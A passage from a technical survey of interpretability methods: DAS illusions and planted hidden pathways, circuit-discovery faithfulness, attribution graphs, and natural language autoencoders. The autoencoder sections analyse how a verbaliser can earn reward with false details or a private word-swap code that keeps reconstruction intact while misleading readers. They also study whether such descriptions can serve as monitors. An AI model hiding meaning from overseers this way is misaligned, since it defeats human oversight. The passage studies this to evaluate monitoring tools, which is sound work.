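Their main technical point is that removing the disconnected part can also make a genuine direction fail. In the three-number network, removing it from the h₃ direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 percent of the effect remains.

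That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescaled it to length 1 in their GPT-2 test. With rescaling, both the h₃ direction and the illusory direction keep their full effect here, because this network's output depends on only one direction of the hidden state, (0, 2, 1), and both remainders point along it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, more than h₃ does. The reply is therefore right that the test can't identify the genuine direction in this network. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where hundreds of directions reach the output. The results for the whole activation and for random weights don't depend on this test.

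Wu and colleagues also interpret an interchange accuracy of 4 percent as a failure to find anything. They point out that, on the log-odds measure, a drop in the correct answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would be a 50 percent effect. But the model's preference in this task is much stronger, at about 33 to 1 on average. Reducing its log-odds by 46.7 percent lowers that preference to about 6.5 to 1, which is a substantial change even though the predicted name usually stays the same.

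In an experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues also object, reasonably, that such a direction may have been trained only to return one answer. The objection doesn't apply to the name task, where the test used new names and sentence templates.

Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got about the same accuracies, 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the feed-forward part. Both sides therefore agree that GPT-2 does not track the position in the feed-forward part. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can produce a misleading effect there, though their case that this is common rests on two tasks and a theoretical argument. Wu and colleagues showed that the diagnostic test Makelov and colleagues used is not generally valid, and that requiring high interchange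 accuracy would have ruled out the feed-forward direction.

### High accuracy through the wrong pathway

High interchange accuracy does not rule out a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which patches depended on them.

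One task was to choose between "he" and "she". When the planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, DAS trained on the modified GPT-2 succeeded on 87 to 91 percent of examples. The pathways supplied most of the decision in at least 90 percent of those successes, and in 81 to 100 percent of successes across all four models. On subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2's own signal is strong, they did so in at most 7 percent of successes in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 percent in Qwen2.5-7B.

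Distance from natural activations did not identify these false successes. On the pronoun task, two distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that triggering a planted pathway often took a smaller shift in activations than changing the answer through the model's own mechanism. Checks based on Mahalanobis distance, like the one in *reward-lens*, gave inconsistent results.

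This also limits a check in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026). In Gemma 3, patches at an important token and at a neighbouring control token moved activations by similar amounts but had very different effects. This is good evidence that general disruption didn't cause the effect at the important token, but it can't rule out a hidden pathway there.

Liu and Chen also tested unmodified models to see how often such pathways occur without being planted. They held later neurons within the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer, and checked how much of the decision survived. At most 0.8 percent of successes with standard methods depended heavily on unusual neuron values. When they barred DAS from the main directions of variation in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of its successes on subject–verb agreement depended heavily on them. The low figure for standard methods is evidence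 only against pathways that push individual neurons out of their normal range. In the modified models, the test caught 80 to 94 percent of false successes of that kind, but at most 2.6 percent of those where only the combination of neuron values was abnormal.

Tanyel and Ayvaz used a simpler check, which compares a learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. For small changes, the effect of patching along a direction d is approximately

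effect = (w · d)(d · Δ)

where Δ is the difference between the two activations and w measures how steeply the output responds to each number. If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), patching the whole activation has an effect of w · Δ = 0. But d = (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of 1/2, because it combines a change that the output ignores with a direction that the input never changes.

In six small models, distributed alignment search (DAS) moved the output significantly further than patching the whole activation did at 16,489 of 18,221 places. Most of this excess came from the training objective. Just before the output, DAS with its usual objective typically moved the answer 1.6 to 3 times as far as switching the whole prompt did. When trained to match the true effect instead, it typically came within 3 percent of it. At 4,300 places inside the networks, DAS had a significant positive effect where patching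 the whole activation did not. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4 percent of the effect of switching the prompt.

The two studies are compatible because Liu and Chen's test doesn't cover pathways that run through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that holding attention fixed removed 58 percent of the total excess inside the networks.

### Training patches to stay close to natural states

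Grant and colleagues propose adding a counterfactual latent loss to DAS. For each patch, they collect natural activations from inputs that already have the values the patch is supposed to produce. The average of these activations, h*, becomes a target for the patched activation ĥ:

loss = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

The training objective adds this loss, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the usual DAS loss. In the experiment with Boundless DAS, small weights brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange accuracy.

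They also tested a version of the loss that applies only to the directions DAS has identified as causal. On artificial data with ten classes, the earth mover's distance along those directions was 0.032 with the usual loss alone and 0.007 with the new loss alone, and accuracy was above 99 percent with both. The new loss also transferred better to classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, smaller distances were associated with higher accuracy on those classes, and distance explained 73 percent of the variation in accuracy. But the runs used different losses, so this doesn't show that the distance itself caused the improvement.

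The method requires natural examples with the right combination of values. The language-model dataset contained few, so Grant and colleagues had to generate new text for every patch. An average can also be a poor target. In their four-number network, the average of the two natural A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network classifies as B. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence and doesn't rule out remaining hidden pathways.

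Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in later layers, which targets the pathways more directly. In GPT-2's pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on neurons outside their normal range from over 98 percent to under 5 percent. The success rate also fell, from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. When they prevented DAS from using the model's genuine signal, it still succeeded on 17 to 41 percent of examples despite the penalty, and at least 92 percent of those successes came through the planted pathways.

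## Circuits and the assumption of one mechanism per task

A patching experiment measures how one change affects one run of the model. A circuit search combines many such measurements, taken on many prompts, into one diagram of how the model does a task. The diagram fits every prompt only if the model uses the same mechanism on all of them, and the usual search assumes this without testing it.

### How a search produces a circuit

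Automated methods treat the model as a graph. Each attention head and each feed-forward part is a node, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node. Even GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, according to Wu and Barez in *Query Circuits* (2026). Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the standard workflow:

1. Collect prompts for the task and pair each one with a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer.
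2. On each prompt, score each edge by how much performance falls when the edge carries its value from the counterfactual run.
3. Average each edge's scores over all the prompts.
4. Keep the top-ranked edges, adding more until the circuit is faithful enough on new prompts. The usual target is a score of at least 0.8.

For n prompts, the averaged score of edge e is

score(e) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ m(xᵢ) − m(xᵢ with e replaced) ]

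where m is usually the log-odds of the correct answer over the counterfactual one. Measuring this directly takes a separate run for every edge. A faster method, EAP-IG, estimates all the scores together using integrated gradients. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced it in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Another common method, ACDC, goes through the edges one at a time and removes those that barely change the output.

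Faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model and with an empty circuit:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

To measure m(circuit), the researcher gives every edge outside the circuit its counterfactual value. In the empty circuit, all edges carry counterfactual values. If the average log-odds are +4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and +2.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 6.4/8, or 0.8. The score exceeds 1 if the circuit outperforms the full model and is negative if the circuit does worse than the empty one.

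### What the average hides

Suppose half the prompts rely on edge A and the other half on edge B, and the search keeps two edges.

| Edge | Score on first half of prompts | Score on second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The search keeps A and B as parts of one circuit, although no prompt uses both. It drops C because C's effects on the two halves of the prompts cancel out, even though C has a larger effect than D on every prompt. Averaging absolute values would keep C but would still merge A and B. The search can also miss rare mechanisms, since an edge that scores 1 on 5 percent of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.05, well below D's average.

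Faithfulness doesn't reveal the merger. If A and B were the only edges that mattered, a circuit containing both would have a faithfulness of 1 on every prompt.

Many methods also combine scores across positions in the text. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that this treats a component as equally relevant everywhere, so the circuit can't show that the model uses an edge at one word but not at another.

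Rai and colleagues tested the effect of merging on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding, in equal parts. In entity binding, the prompt lists which item is in which box and then asks for the contents of one box. Every circuit contained 5 percent of the model's edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
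| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other's task, which suggests that the model does the two tasks differently. Yet the mixed circuit matches or beats each single-task circuit on that circuit's task, so its scores give no reason to suspect a mixture. The evidence of a mixture is in its edges, of which 28 percent appear in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 percent in neither.

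### Variants of the same task

A model can use several mechanisms within one task, so a dataset can mix mechanisms by accident even if it doesn't combine obviously different tasks such as addition and entity binding. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the complexity or the subject matter while keeping the rule for the correct answer. They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on related variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful than the target variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

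The comparison covered 136 pairs of variants across three models. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. About three quarters of the pairs came from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. In a task about completing repeated sequences, circuits transferred both ways in all nine pairs.

One of the largest drops occurred in Qwen2.5-7B. A circuit found on prompts that ask about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. Someone who tested the circuit only on first-item prompts would have taken it for the model's general method of looking up an item.

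The many one-way transfers are harder to interpret. One mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. For example, in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but a circuit found on sums of two did not work on sums of three. The model could be using a single method for both, with an extra step for three numbers. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

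### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can also look different when the model is doing the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and the same five words again, after which the model has to give the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and ran ACDC separately on each band and on a mixture. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

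In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges than circuits for common words. The circuits appeared to specialise by word frequency, but in the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, most of the difference in which edges they contained came from the search itself. Circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, where 1 means identical sets of edges, and repeating the search on new prompts from the same band gave an overlap of only 0.39. When removing any one of several edges has little effect, small differences in the data can change which ones ACDC keeps.

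To test whether the remaining differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges shared by all five conditions and added those found in only one band. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the edges' own band. When the researchers copied an activation from a rare-word prompt into a common-word prompt in the four larger models, the answer followed the copied activation as reliably as when both prompts came from the same band.

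The result of a transfer test depends on which edges the test leaves intact. Many studies use source-level evaluation, which keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes at least one of them. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges the search selected. For the edges common to all conditions, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher under source-level evaluation than under edge-level evaluation, depending on the model. The largest difference was in Pythia-1.4b, where edge-level accuracy was only about 12 percent. Source-level evaluation could make almost any two circuits look interchangeable because it restores so many edges that the search left out.

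### Telling the two cases apart

The two studies' results are compatible because the researchers changed the inputs in different ways. Copying a rare word takes the same steps as copying a common one, but looking up the eighth item in a list, or following a sentence with three people in it instead of two, may take different steps from the simpler versions of those tasks.

Work on a single task, subject–verb agreement, in which the model must choose between singular and plural verbs, supports this explanation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 Small. The circuits fell into two groups that followed the sentence templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between groups. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the sentence structure fixed and changed only the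 frequency of the nouns. Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped about as much as repeated circuits from one band, and the band-specific edges kept 94 to 99 percent of their benefit on other bands.

A transfer test can separate the two cases. The researcher runs each circuit on the other condition's prompts with only the selected edges intact, then compares the loss with the loss when circuits from repeated searches on one condition are tested the same way. To check that this test can detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six of these models, switching off parts of the network had already confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly, while edges specific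 to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

Comparing the edges alone can't replace this test. In the study by Rai and colleagues, pairs of circuits that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45, higher than the 0.37 for the Pythia-1.4b circuits, which did the same computation. The models and search methods differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show that overlap can be a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same computation.

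A failed transfer isn't conclusive either, because the search may have produced a poor circuit. In one example from Wu and Barez, the circuit found on a prompt did not reproduce the model's answer to that prompt, but circuits found on paraphrases of it did. Rai and colleagues estimated noise by resampling their test prompts, which doesn't measure how much the circuit would change if they repeated the search. That variation could explain some of their one-way failures. It is less likely to explain large drops such as the one from 0.93 to 0.27, especially since transfer in that experiment weakened steadily as the positions moved further apart.

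A researcher can group prompts by their edge scores before averaging, instead of guessing which variants need separate circuits. Rai and colleagues did this with a standard clustering algorithm. When the dataset contained two tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one of them. The algorithm also mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed in both directions. However, circuits from the clusters showed a clear division in only four of those pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The researchers also had to tell the algorithm how many variants each single-task dataset contained, which a user wouldn't normally know.

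### When faithfulness picks the wrong circuit

Even if one mechanism does handle every prompt, a high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that the circuit describes it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits with the same number of edges. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. They also measured how often each circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts (or, for one task about years, an acceptable answer). For circuits found by four common search methods, the more faithful circuit gave such answers less often in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs.

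Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to context distortion. Replacing the values on excluded edges also changes the inputs to the remaining components, so a circuit can score well because it tolerates the replacements. To test this, they restored some of the normal signals in 100 wrongly ranked pairs, and the ranking became correct in 96. They had selected these pairs from persistent failures, so the 96 percent doesn't apply to wrong rankings in general.

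Following the score often does little damage when the replacement values come from other prompts, but it can do severe damage when they are zeros. On the task about years, 4.4 percent of the rankings among deliberately edited circuits were wrong with values from other prompts, compared with 53.4 percent with zeros. In the wrongly ranked pairs, the better-scoring circuit gave acceptable answers less often than the other circuit, by an average of 1.2 percentage points with values from other prompts and 25.5 points with zeros.

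Some disagreement between the two measures is harmless. A tiny change in probabilities can flip an answer when two options are nearly tied, and a large change may leave it unchanged. The second measure also replaces values on excluded edges, so it isn't a direct measure of the mechanism.

Very different circuits can also pass every standard check. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for several circuits that do the name-completion task Makelov and colleagues used. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with an added penalty for reusing its edges. This produced two circuits that both chose the right name every time:

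- The first had 1,158 edges and the second 1,289.
- They shared 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the combined total. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.
- Deleting either circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46 percent, close to chance for a choice between two names.

By the usual criteria, each of the two circuits is sufficient and necessary for the task. A researcher who found only one would have good scores and no sign that the other existed. Chen and colleagues went on to find 20 such circuits, and the set of edges shared by all of them shrank as they found more. They also found a circuit with only three edges, and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of those edges.

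They conclude that the model supports many mechanisms for one task in normal operation. The experiments show that accuracy and sparsity don't identify a unique circuit, but the conclusion about normal operation is less certain. Each circuit ran with all other edges set to zero, which can put the remaining components in states they never reach in the full model. The full model therefore doesn't necessarily use every set of edges that can do the task alone.

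### Attribution graphs for single prompts

An attribution graph avoids averaging over prompts by explaining one prediction on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build these graphs with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it reads the input of a feed-forward part and predicts the output as a sum of a few latents. In their cross-layer version, a latent can contribute to the feed-forward output of its own layer and every later layer. The prediction for layer ℓ is

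ŷ_ℓ = D₁,ℓ z₁ + D₂,ℓ z₂ + … + D_ℓ,ℓ z_ℓ

where z_k holds the strengths of the latents at layer k, and the matrix D_k,ℓ holds the directions they write to layer ℓ.

Swapping these predictions in for all the feed-forward parts gives a replacement model. The best replacement for an 18-layer language model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong and easy prompts, on which the original was more than 80 percent confident.

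A replacement model that gives different answers from the original would be of little use for explaining it, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement for each prompt to produce a local replacement model. They add the transcoder's exact error in each feed-forward output on that prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much information each token takes from each earlier token, and the scaling factors that keep activations at a standard size.

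With these parts frozen, the interactions between latents are linear. The edge from latent s to latent t has the value

contribution = strength of s × weight from s to t

and the contributions to a latent add up exactly to its input. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs and the errors. An error node contributes to other nodes, but it has no inputs of its own and no label.

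The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because error nodes make up any difference. If a feed-forward part outputs 10 along some direction and the transcoder predicts 7, the error node supplies 3. If the transcoder predicts 0, the error node supplies all 10, and the output is still exact. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds that the match holds only for the given input, because the errors are specific to that input. The graph can't show how the model would treat even a slightly different prompt.

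### How completeness scores work

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of each node's direct inputs that comes from tokens and latents instead of errors, averaged with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that begins at the prompt's tokens when traced all the way back.

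Suppose an output gets 50 percent of its input from latent P, 30 percent from latent Q and 20 percent from an error node. P gets all its input from tokens, while Q gets half from tokens and half from another error node. Giving the output a weight of 1, the scores are:

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.3) ≈ 0.81

replacement = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it counts every explained step, even on a path that later runs into an error. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. When they used ordinary transcoders, which contribute to only one layer, completeness barely changed, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

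These scores help researchers notice when the dictionary lacks the concepts in a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from, but they could see that the explanation was missing.

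The warning is weaker when contributions cancel, because the scores use each contribution's absolute size. Suppose a latent receives +10 and −9 from two other latents and +1 from an error node. The error node supplies half of the net input of 2, but only 5 percent of the total by absolute size. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) describe a related problem in *DifFRACT*, which applies the method to image generators. They make graphs smaller by summing each latent's contributions over all positions, so a latent that adds 3 in one position and subtracts 3 in another appears to do nothing.

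### Failures that leave the scores high

Frozen attention is the largest gap in these graphs, and it creates no error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer to a latent that was active just after the letter B in the list of options. It did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that knowledge affected the answer by changing which option the model attended to, and the graph treats attention patterns as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

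*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) offers a partial remedy. Its method trains a model further so that attention uses far fewer connections, then traces which ones carry each edge of the graph. The retrained GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs than the original to account for 90 percent of the attribution. The graph shows more clearly which attention connections carry the information, but it describes the retrained model rather than the original.

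Inactive latents also leave no error. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that promote a "can't answer" response, and latents for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answered a question about a person it didn't know, a user would need to see why the "can't answer" latents were off, but by default the graph shows only active latents. A concept that activates the wrong latent is also hard to notice, because the scores count that latent's contribution as explained regardless of its label.

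A transcoder can predict the right values by a different method from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by changing latents and comparing the effects in the local replacement model and the original. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew in later layers. The graphs were still informative, since the influence they showed of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second of deleting the first.

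A better score can even come with a less accurate picture of the steps. On a prompt about capital cities, a graph made with ordinary transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The graph made with cross-layer transcoders merged the repeated Copenhagen latents into the first layer, which made it easier to read but hid this interaction. If the interaction also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph misrepresents that model.

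*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) draws a related distinction between reconstructing the outputs of individual layers and reproducing the behaviour of the whole model. It counts the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction. In its tests, the transcoders' reconstruction error fell between those of two replacements built from the model's own neurons, but transcoders changed the model's output substantially more than any neuron-based replacement did.

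Completeness scores also depend on how much of the graph the user sees. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) compared two simplified graphs for a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their automatic method grouped 458 latents and reached a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A graph made by people used 21 latents and scored 0.70 and 0.30. They then used each graph's groups to try to change the model's answer for 49 other states to Austin. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human ones for 38, despite the large difference in scores.

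Both scores also rose with conversation length when Der and colleagues computed them on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. One explanation they suggest is that the model spreads its computation over more latents in longer conversations, but they did not test this. Until someone does, a threshold chosen on short conversations may be too lenient for long ones.

### Circuits for single prompts without a replacement model

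Wu and Barez avoid transcoder errors by searching the original model for a circuit for each prompt. On multiple-choice exam questions, circuits with 1.3 percent of the model's edges recovered about 60 percent of its performance on average. The method samples several candidate circuits and keeps the one with the best score, so it depends on that score being reliable.

Ordinary faithfulness is unstable on single prompts because its denominator can be very small. On one question, the correct option's advantage in probability over the average wrong option was −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 with a counterfactual prompt and 0.10 for the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness was 2.15. On another question the three values were 0.96, 0.53 and −0.13, and faithfulness was −1.57. Wu and Barez propose a score that stays between 0 and 1:

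score = 1 − min( |full model − circuit| / |full model − counterfactual|, 1 )

Both circuits score 0 on this measure. Wu and colleagues argue that extremely poor scores on single prompts usually come from how faithfulness is defined, not from a defect in the circuit. That explanation fits the first question, where all three values are close to zero, but not the second, where the full model strongly favours the correct option and the circuit does not.

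## Models that describe activations in words

With an attribution graph, the user has to work out what the labelled latents mean together. A verbaliser avoids this step by writing its explanation in English. Unlike an SAE, which can only return latents from its dictionary, a verbaliser can write any sentence, including one that is specific and false.

The two main designs rely on different assumptions about when the text is true. One is that text resembling good training answers is also true, and the other is that text is true if another model can recover the activation from it.

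### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues made their activation oracles, the verbalisers that answer questions, by further training copies of the models they wanted to read. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a placeholder for each activation. At each placeholder, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own early-layer activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The scaling lets one oracle read activations from different layers, whose typical lengths differ. It also removes a possible sign of trouble, because an activation ten times longer than usual enters the oracle at the same length as any other.

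The training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about an assistant's hidden instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate
- yes/no questions about a text, such as whether it is positive or whether it is true
- requests to write up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations

The researchers trained the oracle on examples with known answers. This moved its answers closer to the correct ones but did not teach it to express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle often guesses wrong and answers even when its confidence is low.

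Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10 percent. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it invented an unrelated explanation about how memorable a brand name was. They found such errors harder to recognise than those in unprompted descriptions, because the oracle can build a plausible answer around the question.

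### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, needs no correct answers to learn from. Its verbaliser and its reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from the description, both start as copies of the model under study. If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, both scaled to length 1, the verbaliser's reward is

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 cos(h, ĥ) − 2

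so it depends only on the angle between them.

Before this training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both parts on guesses from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude received snippets of text and generated guesses about which features a language model would use to predict what came next. The researchers trained the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. Claude received only the text, so its guesses were not measurements of what the activations contained.

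After the warm start, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations, and training on the reward raised this to between 60 and 80 percent. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-started verbaliser helps keep the text readable.

### Useful descriptions with false details

Researchers call a fluent, specific claim with no basis a confabulation. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulation in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They used one language model as three separate judges:

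- The utility judge sees only the description and answers multiple-choice questions, for example about the source text's topic or how it continues.
- The source-support judge sees the description and the source text. It splits the description into individual claims and marks each as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- The writing judge sees only the description and counts passages that are unclear, repetitive or inconsistent with each other.

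| Model described | Classification questions answered correctly | True continuation picked out of ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can be mostly false and still useful, because it often gets the theme right and the details wrong. In one source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. An autoencoder for Qwen produced a description that correctly identified the topic as someone's real name but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude models. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and most false claims were still related to the text.

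False details would matter less if a reader could still use the description to tell a true account of the text from a false one. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on about 95 conversations for each of two models. A language model wrote a true account of each conversation, then edited it into eight false ones that changed one or two claims. Another language model read the autoencoder's description and picked the account it thought was true. Its score is the share of false accounts that the true one beats, with ties counting as half. Because the wording alone can give the answer away, Denamganaï reports the gain over a floor measured with mismatched descriptions:

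gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The gain was 12 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 percent for Gemma-3-12B. With a floor of 0.60, a gain of 12 percent means a score of about 0.65. The same judge's gain was 92 to 100 percent when it read the conversation itself. An activation oracle's answers did little better than the descriptions, with a gain of 19 percent. Automated readers were much better at telling which conversation a description came from, with gains of 58 to 74 percent for Qwen.

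### Does training make the descriptions less true?

Lek and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on three models with the standard method and tested the autoencoders throughout training. A confabulation index rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B.

The name of the index is slightly misleading, because half of it measures bad writing:

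index = ½ × (share of bad claims now / share at the start + writing defects now / defects at the start)

The share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose by at most about 11 percentage points, from an already high level. Writing defects at least roughly doubled, rising by 0.71 to 1.00 per description to around 1.5. Most of the rise in the index therefore comes from writing defects. Correlations within a training run are also weak evidence of causation, since any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be correlated.

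Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training on Claude models. The two studies used different models and judges, which may explain the disagreement. Neither found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful.

### Why the reward permits false claims

A false claim can earn a reward if it usually appears in descriptions of similar activations. Suppose a text is about Korea's Joseon dynasty but names no king, and its activation is (1, 0). The verbaliser is choosing between two descriptions:

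- "A historical text" is true but vague. The reconstructor turns it into (0.8, 0.6), and the reward is 2 × 0.8 − 2 = −0.4.
- "A text about King Jungjong of Joseon" is false. The reconstructor has mostly seen this phrase with activations for Korean history, so it outputs (0.96, 0.28), and the reward is 2 × 0.96 − 2 = −0.08.

The false description gets the higher reward. "A text about the Joseon dynasty" might earn the same reward, but training would not favour it over the false description.

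Results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fit this explanation. On average, deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones, so the related false claims were helping reconstruction.

Denamganaï proves a more general point, that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Suppose the verbaliser swaps the words "trademark" and "copyright" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. If σ is the swap, then

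(reconstructor ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ verbaliser) = reconstructor ∘ verbaliser

Every reconstruction is the same as before, but a person reading the description learns the wrong subject.

The proof shows what the score allows, but trained autoencoders may not do it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French, reconstruction became only slightly worse, so their autoencoders probably didn't rely on a private code. Denamganaï found some private conventions in Gemma's autoencoder but none in Qwen's, and readers had trouble recognising true accounts from either.

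The wording of the warm start strongly affects how truthful the descriptions are. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner (2026) deliberately trained an autoencoder to begin with implausible descriptions. After reward training, it explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for a normal autoencoder, but only 0.7 percent of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6 percent. A developer who looked only at reconstruction would have considered the two almost equally good. According to Lek and colleagues, the same study found that the normal autoencoder's claims also became less plausible during training.

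### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues point out that some true information also doesn't increase the standard reward. The best reconstruction from a description depends only on the average of the activations that fit it. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and it is correctly described as horizontal. This rules out two of the four options, but the average of the other two is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four. The expected reward is therefore −2 with or without the description.

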